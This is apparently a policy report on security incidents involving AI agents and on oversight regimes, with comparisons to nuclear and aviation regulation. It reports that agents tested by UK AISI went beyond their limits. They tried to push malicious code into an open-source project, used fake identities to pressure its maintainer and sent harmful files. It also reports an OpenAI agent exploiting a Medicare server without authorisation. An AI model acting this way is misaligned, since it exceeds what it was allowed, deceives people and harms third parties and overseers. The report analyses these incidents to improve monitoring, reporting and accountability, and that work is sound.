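Government tests can go wrong in much the same way as companies' tests. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives a full account.

UK AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in total, to compare a new range with an existing one. In 10 of these runs, agents took actions outside the limits of the test, 19 in all.

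| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These rates are a poor guide to how the models generally behave. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

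In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Such settings had been common in tests of frontier models. UK AISI had also made mistakes. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. Yet agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had specifically told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet.

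OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach four days before UK AISI's agents began to misbehave, which makes the agents' open internet connection harder to excuse. UK AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Even a specialist government tester may be slow to react to another organisation's incident.

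UK AISI responded to the incident better than it had prepared for it. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the misbehaviour had gone on for up to three days. UK AISI had no system for watching the tests live, so the team caught it through general network monitoring. The institute published its findings by 6 August. It detected the incident itself and sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic had detected theirs, though three cases are too few to show that government testers are generally better at detecting such incidents.

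UK AISI announced several changes:

- tighter network controls on its cyber ranges, like those it already used in all its other tests, with internet access allowed only when staff can justify it;
- live monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions;
- checks that each task is correctly set up and that an agent can solve it by the intended route;
- a review of past tests for similar behaviour.

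These would address the main causes of the incident. UK AISI said the network controls and the monitoring were still in progress, and it was still discussing the scope of an independent review with METR.

For a developer, a government tester is in some ways another supplier. It gets access to models with fewer safeguards than any customer's version, and it may run them on systems the developer does not control. Companies had already had trouble with private testers. Nolan, citing The Information, reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's four incidents, gave Meta's model the internet access it used to break into another company's system.

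Sharing information with government testers creates a separate risk. Anthropic gave them the design of its safeguards and a record of known weaknesses. A hacker who stole these documents from the institute would know where to attack. No such theft is publicly known, and the access clearly helped the testers find flaws. But each additional organisation that holds such documents needs to protect them as carefully as the developer does, and a partnership that improves a product may also increase the number of places from which they could be stolen.

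### Expertise on a small budget

Supporters of these partnerships argue that they teach governments how frontier models work and give companies access to skills they lack. Work in 2025 supports both points. CAISI turned two apparently harmless flaws into a working attack, and UK AISI found weaknesses in several rounds of OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both found sustained testing more productive than a single test before release, because testers get to know the system well.

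That benefit depends on keeping skilled people, which CAISI has struggled to do. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reports that CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired and dismissed a director within days in April 2026. His successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been acting director since. In October, the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

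Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, and more money would do little to reassure the public if the results stayed private.

AP also reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which slightly overstates the change. In October, the company Scale AI published a chemistry test developed with CAISI, and it has used the test to compare about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The guidance on control incidents also came out that month. CAISI does seem to have stopped publishing its own reports on how particular systems perform, which Congress asked about in August. Those reports would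 let outsiders judge whether the testing works.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and for a stronger CAISI. This suggests that OpenAI finds the partnership valuable. But OpenAI also wants a single set of national rules in an area where several states have passed their own laws, so its support is not purely a judgement on the quality of CAISI's work.

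### Credibility without inspection

The main objection to testing partnerships is that they give a company the government's credibility without the government inspecting its security. Companies do cite the partnerships in their favour. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists UK AISI and CAISI among the organisations that have tested its models. OpenAI writes that outside analysis of its systems' security "builds accountability and trust".

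Anthropic's description is accurate because it refers to tests of models. OpenAI's is easier to misread because a customer might think "the security of our systems" includes the company's own network. OpenAI could have prevented that misunderstanding by stating that the institutes had not inspected its contractors, its incident logs or how it stores model weights.

Anthropic and OpenAI had been CAISI's partners for well over a year when, in 2026, Anthropic published its own source code and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Meta, which does not appear in CAISI's announcements of 2024 or May 2026, had a similar incident during a test. A customer would have learned very little from government partnerships about which of the three companies could contain its agents.

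This does not mean that the partnerships failed, because they were not designed to check software releases or test environments. It also does not show that they misled anyone. That would require evidence that a customer, investor or government department had skipped its own checks because CAISI or UK AISI had tested a model. No such case is known, so the danger raised in the objection is plausible but its size is unknown.

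The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept the results of AI on "institutional faith" alone. For company security, governments could start by adding a yearly visit to each existing agreement. Officials would check a short list of measures, such as those in RAND's SL3 benchmark, and publish which ones they had verified without describing how the measures work. Different officials could test the models and check security, since finding a jailbreak and auditing access to a data centre require different skills. With $10 million a year, CAISI probably could not take on the security checks without more staff, and the companies would have to agree to let officials in.

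## Australia's agreement with Anthropic, the Medicare breach and the duty to report

On 1 April 2026, before its AI safety institute was fully running, Australia signed its first agreement with a frontier developer, a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic and Tim Ayres, the industry minister, for Australia. Ayres and Charlton (2026), in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, called it the first arrangement of its kind. In September, OpenAI told an Australian agency that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI had known about the breach for about a month by then. The agreement and the breach involve different companies, but together they raise the question of whether a company has to tell a government about a security failure.

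### What the memorandum covers

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) has five parts:

1. The first sets out shared aims and records Anthropic's commitment to uphold Australia's laws and values.
2. The second, on safety, provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of what AI can do and what risks it brings. Anthropic will also explore working with Australian universities.
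3. The third concerns the economy. The parties will use Anthropic's Economic Index to study AI's effects on industries such as farming and health care, and Anthropic will follow the government's expectations for data centres.
4. The fourth has the heading "Promoting supply chain security", but its only clause is about forecasting how much infrastructure AI will need in the region.
5. The fifth covers start-ups, training and the use of AI in the public service.

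These clauses do not address the security of Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic does not promise to protect its model weights, check its contractors or tell Australia about a breach. The parties also state that they do not intend the memorandum to have legal effect, and it does not commit either of them to future arrangements.

In announcing the agreement, Anthropic (2026) said it would share findings on emerging capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The signed text mentions neither. Its phrase "technical exchanges and collaborations" is broad enough to include both, so Anthropic's description may turn out to be accurate, but an official who wanted a joint evaluation would have to cite the announcement instead of the agreement.

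Security does not seem to have been the government's main interest either. A ministerial brief released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) lists encouraging Anthropic's investment in Australia among the government's aims, along with managing AI's effects on the economy and society. The brief also names safety as one area in which to turn "intent into action". But Australia's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic's main partner for the safety work, was still "being established" on 25 May, according to the department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which describes a separate agreement with Britain. The department's *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* gives safety more space, with several paragraphs on joint research.

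Amodei signed the memorandum within a day or so of the leak of Claude Code's source code, but the timing was a coincidence. An email released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) shows that officials had a date for the meeting by 5 March, nearly four weeks before the leak. A second email, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026), shows them preparing for it on 17 March. The leak was also not a failure of the memorandum, which was new and does not cover software releases.

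### An agent in the Medicare portal

OpenAI has no publicly known agreement of this kind with Australia's federal government, but it does have one with the state of South Australia. Godde's *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed it in August 2026. techAU's *South Australia just inked a historic AI deal with OpenAI* says the deal covers training, research and the use of AI in state departments, including to strengthen the state's cyber defences. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, but nothing public shows that Brockman or the state's officials knew of it when they signed.

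Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which give the fullest account of the breach. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and found that, without an account or password, it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

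The breach happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days later in Australian time. The often-quoted figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
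| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to a member of staff seeing it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the email's arrival to the Prime Minister's office learning of the breach | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

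Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It might not have done this review without that much larger incident.

OpenAI was also slow to report what it had found, and it chose a poor channel. It wrote to an inbox that takes tips about security flaws from the public and that Services Australia's staff checked once a day. Australia's delays came after that, and the AI Safety Institute, which was supposed to be the government's expert contact with AI companies, also waited nine days to hear of the breach. A law that forced OpenAI to report sooner would not have fixed Australia's delays unless it also named an office that had to read the report and pass it on.

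### The hearing of 6 October

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee on AI. He apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

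This last admission is a reason to reward disclosure, because OpenAI could have stayed silent with little risk of discovery. It also shows how much Australia depended on the company, because Services Australia had not noticed an intruder running instructions on its server for almost three months.

The Medicare breach was one of several incidents. OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public, and the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the review went back to November 2025.

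According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Two days is far better than 83, but this is a single case described by the company, and it happened while OpenAI was under intense political pressure in Australia. It also means that an OpenAI agent had got into another government's systems.

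Anthropic's witnesses had an easier time. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The memorandum can't be credited for this, because Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems and nothing in the memorandum would have directed them away from Australian ones.

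Both companies told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said it would set "clear expectations", and that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions. Orr said Anthropic would already notify Australia "within a matter of days, or sooner". That fits how Anthropic acted in July, when it took about four days from starting its review to notify the organisations it could reach. But Orr was describing company policy, which Anthropic could change on its own.

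The companies' support for mandatory reporting committed them to little at this stage, because nobody had yet proposed a deadline, a definition of an incident or a fine. A company can support a reporting law in general and then lobby for a definition that excludes most of what happens to it. Existing laws show how much the definition affects what companies must report.

### Reporting laws elsewhere

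California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to follow California's law more closely, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

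The table applies each deadline to the Medicare breach, on the assumption that the clock started on 12 August.

| Rules | Deadline for a report | Date due | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 27 August | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 15 August | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
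| EU, AI Act and code of practice | 5 days after learning of the model's role in a serious cybersecurity breach; other periods for other harms | 17 August | Outside evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The breach would probably not have triggered any of the three deadlines. If it had triggered them, OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed all three, by 14 to 26 days.

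In California, an incident counts if unauthorised access to model weights or a loss of control over a model kills or injures someone. It also counts if a catastrophic risk leads to harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent hurt nobody, did little known damage and is not known to have deceived OpenAI, so the breach almost certainly falls outside the definition.

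New York's law was not yet in force, and because it resembles California's, the breach would probably have fallen outside it as well.

The European rules come closest. The code's five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks. On 2 August, ten days before OpenAI recorded the breach, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers. OpenAI could still argue that the breach was not serious, that it happened outside Europe, and that the Act regulates models put on the European market, while the model involved was unreleased. Those arguments are reasonable, and no public ruling has settled them.

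Even if the breach had qualified under all of these rules, OpenAI would have had to report it to regulators in California, New York and the European Union, which may or may not have passed the warning on. Services Australia needed to be told directly because its server was vulnerable.

The deadlines also don't shorten the longest delay, the time a company takes to discover an incident, because they start only after discovery. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August and met New York's 72-hour limit, the report would have arrived 57 days after the break-in instead of 83. A company that never reviews its agents' past runs would have no deadline to meet. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, or the companies that look hardest for incidents will bear the greatest burden.

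### Penalties and broken promises

A fine of $1 million is about two days' spending on OpenAI's review of its data. It would hardly deter a large developer, although the bad publicity might. Europe's maximum fine is much higher, at 3% of turnover, which would be $600 million for a hypothetical company with a turnover of $20 billion.

More importantly for voluntary commitments, California's law also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights and responds to critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the company does not follow its framework, whereas such policies previously carried no legal penalty. But the company still writes the framework itself. Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders covered by its security standard just before it put the standard into effect, and the prospect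 of a fine gives every developer a reason to word its promises as cautiously. The European code gives signatories somewhat less freedom, because they must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders.

Audits are the weakest part of these laws. California requires developers only to describe how much they use outside assessors. Outside evaluators under the European code mainly examine models, as CAISI and UK AISI do, so they could miss an unmonitored training run or a careless contractor.

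None of these laws has yet produced public figures that could show whether reporting improves security. California's emergency office is due to publish its first annual summary in 2027, with the incidents combined and the companies' names removed. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York will have no reports to count until its law takes effect. European companies report to the Commission's AI Office, and the code does not provide for publishing those reports.

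California's first summary may well be short, because the Medicare breach falls below the state's threshold and Anthropic's four break-ins probably do too. It could list no incidents even though OpenAI alone has contacted more than 100 organisations. The summary will also be anonymous, so researchers won't be able to use it to compare companies that made a voluntary commitment with those that did not.

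### What Australia plans to do

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a safety regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government expects to bring its national AI standards to parliament in 2027. The government is also considering making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The police had not opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and said nobody had formally reported a crime.

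The government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Albanese told reporters these included mandatory reporting. But the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, as quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government's promise therefore goes further than the review, and it is not yet law. If the final definition keeps "misaligned behaviour", it would cover the Medicare breach, which California's definition does not.

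The parliamentary committee's final report went into more detail. It recommended clear reporting deadlines, independent audits, and evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Such evaluators might have noticed the Medicare breach before August, since they could have read the agent's transcripts themselves. Companies that train their models abroad, as OpenAI does, could meet the requirement through safety institutes in other countries. That would be cheaper for Australia, but it would depend on institutes whose own access is often voluntary. In Britain's House of Commons, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in the law that include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of statutory powers to obtain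 models.

The Australian committee also wanted to stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, while leaving them free to investigate independently. The argument for this is that a company that expects a fine for every honest report will define incidents narrowly and write as little as it can. The drawback is that a company might escape punishment for a serious failure by reporting it quickly, unless the regulator can prove the failure from other evidence. There may be very little other evidence of a breach like the one at Medicare, which Services Australia had not noticed.

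## Nuclear power: peer inspection and security drills

Australia's parliamentary committee wanted AI companies to report their failures candidly and regulators to keep the power to investigate them. American nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement since 1979. Industry inspectors give each operator a frank, private assessment, and a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can order the operator to shut down its reactors.

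The industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. A presidential commission concluded that complying with regulations was not enough and urged operators to "set and police" their own standards. GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditors, quotes this advice and examines the results. INPO is still active. Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman spoke at its conference for chief executives in November 2025.

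### Private grades

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes inspections by teams of 15 to 20 people, who visit each plant about every two years. Some members come from other utilities, which lent INPO more than 600 staff for short assignments in 2006. The teams watch control-room crews work in a simulator, examine maintenance and engineering, and judge whether managers put safety first. The standards they apply often exceed legal requirements.

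At a final meeting, the team gives the utility's chief executive a grade for the plant. The grades run from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The next team checks whether the plant has fixed its problems.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not publish the grades it gives plants, but chief executives must meet to discuss the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Those with badly run plants therefore have to face their peers. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal-fired units.

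INPO has no legal authority over its members. If a utility ignores its findings, INPO can take them to the chief executive, then to the board, and finally it can suspend the utility's membership. As of 2007, it had never suspended a member, but a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities sponsor, reviews INPO's reports for anything that might make a plant uninsurable.

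The NRC's inspectors at each plant must read INPO's reports, but they may not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. INPO told GAO that wider distribution would make plant staff less candid and encourage utilities to defend themselves and aim only for the legal minimum. This is a reasonable argument, but the secrecy also means the public gets less safety information. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

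The NRC also cut one type of special inspection in 1982, from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. By 1991, GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. Even so, the 1982 cut shows that a good voluntary scheme can give a regulator a reason to inspect less.

### Hostages of each other

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of how the nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island. The title refers to the theory behind the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that an accident at one plant harms every operator, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. INPO also says this is why the industry supports it. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation" and argues that, contrary to conventional wisdom, self-regulation can work remarkably well.

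An accident at one plant can harm the others politically, because the public may turn against all reactors, and also financially. Jack Devanney, a blogger who harshly criticizes the NRC, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, in effect made the plants insure one another. He considers INPO voluntary only in theory, since a plant that didn't belong would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance.

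Sharing the consequences of an accident does not by itself stop operators from cutting corners, because an operator that does so keeps the savings while much of the damage falls on others. The other operators therefore need a way to find out who is cutting corners, which INPO's inspections provide, and a way to make that operator stop.

### Safer plants, several possible causes

Nuclear plants improved enormously after INPO's foundation. INPO gives these figures for the typical US plant:

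| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns a year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
| Workers' combined radiation dose | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |
| Rate of industrial accidents | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |

These are outcome measures, but every US operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. INPO writes that it does not "take credit for this success", though it takes pride in having contributed.

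Regulation changed at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises the additional rules and stricter enforcement that followed the accident. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, NEI, credits the utilities' own safety culture, a strong NRC, INPO, and the NRC's shift towards rules based on risk.

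INPO acknowledges that replacing steam generators also contributed to the improvement. In the early 1980s, leaking and ruptured tubes in the old generators had caused a lot of lost output and several significant safety events.

Ownership may have mattered too. From around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at the rest, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for LSE (2014), Hausman suggests that the new owners managed their plants better because every long shutdown cost them profit.

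That result is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. In any case, the sales came too late to explain most of the rise in output, since a closely related measure had reached about 91% by 2000, according to INPO's charts.

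INPO probably contributed to the improvement, because its teams found specific faults that plants then fixed. By INPO's own account, one team found a transformer problem that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure. These trends can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without INPO.

### Peach Bottom: the warnings came first

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a better test, because INPO's confidential warnings became public. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a history of the case to a board committee at Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator. The company forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

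| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds "clear evidence of declining performance" and tells the chief executive | |
| December 1985 to January 1986 | Gives the plant a 5, the lowest grade | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises management and issues a $200,000 penalty |
| October to November 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | Chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Learns that operators are sleeping on duty and orders a shutdown a week later |
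| September 1987 | Returns the grade to 5 | |

INPO had identified the problem 27 months before the shutdown. Pate told the chief executive in January 1986 that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert reports in its *Peach Bottom chronology* that INPO listed 431 shortfalls in its letter, 141 of them involving staff performance.

But the NRC had seen the problem too. The June 1986 penalty followed numerous operator errors, and the NRC had described a "generally complacent attitude" among operators. INPO also raised the plant's grade that autumn. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reports that by the end of March 1987, operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months. They had therefore probably started by about the time of INPO's October visit. The NRC did not discover this through its inspections either, but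 from a tip. NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987) dates the tip to 24 March and the shutdown order to 31 March.

Philadelphia Electric had responded to its critics with an improvement programme in 1985 and a more comprehensive one in 1986. Austin admitted that these efforts "did not correct the root causes" of the operators' behaviour, although anyone who judged the company by its plans would have seen progress. In interviews after the shutdown, at least one person described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

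Peer pressure on the chief executive had little effect even then. A panel of industry advisers told him and his colleagues that they were not accepting the company's share of the blame. The company at first refused INPO's request to see its internal investigation. In September 1987, managers told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant, but the commissioners rejected this explanation.

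The company now needed the NRC's approval to restart the reactors. It reorganised, hired new managers and in January 1988 accepted full responsibility. The NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest until then, and individual fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. INPO had diagnosed the problems early and largely accurately, but the reactors stopped only after the regulator ordered it.

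### Davis-Besse: everyone missed it

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole measured four inches by five and was six inches deep, down to a thin stainless-steel liner. GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

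The acid came from cooling water that had leaked through cracks. An NRC team found that evidence of the corrosion had existed since at least 1998. During refuelling in 2000, an NRC inspector at the plant was shown rust and acid deposits on the lid. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, NRC staff prepared an order in late 2001 to shut the plant for inspection, then shelved it and let the reactor run until 16 February 2002.

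INPO's part is harder to judge here than at Peach Bottom because INPO keeps its grades private. Its confidential report on the corrosion leaked to the press in November 2002 (Ideastream Public Media, 2002), but INPO wrote it after the discovery. INPO teams visit each plant about every two years, so they would normally have inspected this one at least once between 1998 and the discovery. No public record shows that they warned the owner about the lid.

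INPO's system for sharing experience should also have helped. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that two plants had similar corrosion in 1987. A task force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse was preventable, and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on what they already knew. INPO began special visits to look for this kind of leak in 2003, a year after the damage was found.

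The usual performance measures, output and emergency shutdowns, did not reveal the problem because a corroding reactor lid affects neither until it fails. A plant can therefore have excellent results on both while its safety margin disappears. A weakness in how an AI company guards its model weights can also go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

### Mock attacks

INPO's inspections mainly concern accidents. To test security against attackers more directly, the NRC staged mock terrorist attacks from 1991 to 2001. One team tried to reach and sabotage vital equipment while the plant's guards tried to stop it. No law required these exercises, but every operator agreed to take part. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed the reports on all 80 exercises.

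In 35 of the 80 drills, the plants used only the defences in their security plans, and 19 (54%) failed to stop the attackers at least once. In the other 45, the plants had strengthened their defences for the drill, and 10 (22%) failed at least once. Plants had time to add defences because the NRC gave them as much as a year's notice, and they could remove the extra defences afterwards.

Even 54% may understate the weakness. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 exercises, plants used more guards than their plans required, on average 80% more. The written reports recorded extra guards in only 11 of the 80 exercises, so some plants that appeared to use their normal defences may also have used extra guards.

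The mock attackers were also weaker than real ones would be. They were off-duty guards and managers with no training in terrorist tactics, and most carried rubber guns. The NRC never gave them all the capabilities that plants were supposed to withstand. The official in charge said a full test would have produced too many failures and might have ended the programme. Any government body that needs AI companies' consent to test them faces the same temptation to make the tests easy.

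The NRC had approved every plant's security plan, yet more than half of the plants that relied on their plan's defences failed. A drill can reveal such weaknesses because it tests how the parts of a defence work together under time pressure. Suppose an alarm sounds within one minute and guards arrive four minutes later, both as the plan requires. Intruders who need only three minutes to reach their target would get there before the guards, even though the plant had followed its plan. A drill also tests what people understand, and in seven of the exercises guards misunderstood or misapplied the rules on deadly force.

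The industry proposed to run its own assessments instead. GAO's evidence gives some reason to doubt that this would have worked. Plants already sent the NRC a security self-assessment every quarter, and from the start of 2001 to mid-2003, none of the 104 plants reported a problem. NRC inspectors recorded 72 low-level security violations in 2000 and 2001, including a guard who slept on duty for more than half an hour. Plants had to report only the most serious problems, so they were not necessarily hiding anything. But inspectors had found all the examples GAO described.

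The NRC (2003) objected that the auditors' draft report was unbalanced, that it dwelt on the past and that the problems were relatively minor. The NRC had ordered plants to tighten security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it had also suspended its annual security inspections and the mock attacks, so it had less evidence about whether the new measures worked.

GAO wanted the NRC to make the security exercises compulsory and more frequent, and to use properly trained mock attackers. The NRC redesigned the exercises, and in 2005 Congress passed a law that required them regularly. Operators could no longer decline an exercise, although compulsory exercises can still be too easy.

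### How far the model fits AI companies

AI companies share some of the conditions that helped INPO. Only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, compared with INPO's 27 members in 2007, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room. The companies also have staff with the skills to inspect one another.

A failure at one AI company can also hurt the others. Australia's planned regulator would cover every AI company, although the agent that broke into the Medicare website was OpenAI's. But AI companies compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did in 1979, when most sold power at regulated prices. A customer who loses confidence in one developer can move to another, so a failure at one company might help its competitors. Inspectors from a competing company would also see research secrets worth stealing. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn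 for commercial advantage, and AI companies would find that promise harder to keep.

Sharing failure reports would be easier. Nuclear plants send INPO more than 2,000 reports a year, typically within 50 days of an event. A similar exchange might have helped Anthropic and Meta, which both had trouble with Irregular's test machines. But the nuclear timetable would be too slow for AI companies. OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet in late May 2026, and a report sent 50 days later would have arrived around the time those agents broke into Hugging Face. Inspections every two years would also miss several generations of models.

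AI companies have no known equivalent of INPO's grades. The auditors in the 2026 accord will report to each company's board and have no common scale, so chief executives will not have to explain a poor grade to their competitors. A common inspectorate would also cost much more than governments now spend. INPO's budget was $81.6 million in 2007, about eight times CAISI's current budget, even without adjusting for inflation.

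The largest difference is in enforcement. The 2026 accord does not tie a company's insurance to its audit results. AI companies also have no operating licence that US officials could suspend if a company responded to a damning audit the way Philadelphia Electric responded to INPO.

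## Aviation: voluntary reporting and its limits

US airlines need a federal licence to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground their aircraft, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a legal duty to investigate every civil aviation accident. Pilots, mechanics and airlines also report their own mistakes voluntarily, in return for some protection from punishment. Voluntary reporting has removed hazards that inspectors had missed, but it once helped an airline keep flying uninspected aircraft.

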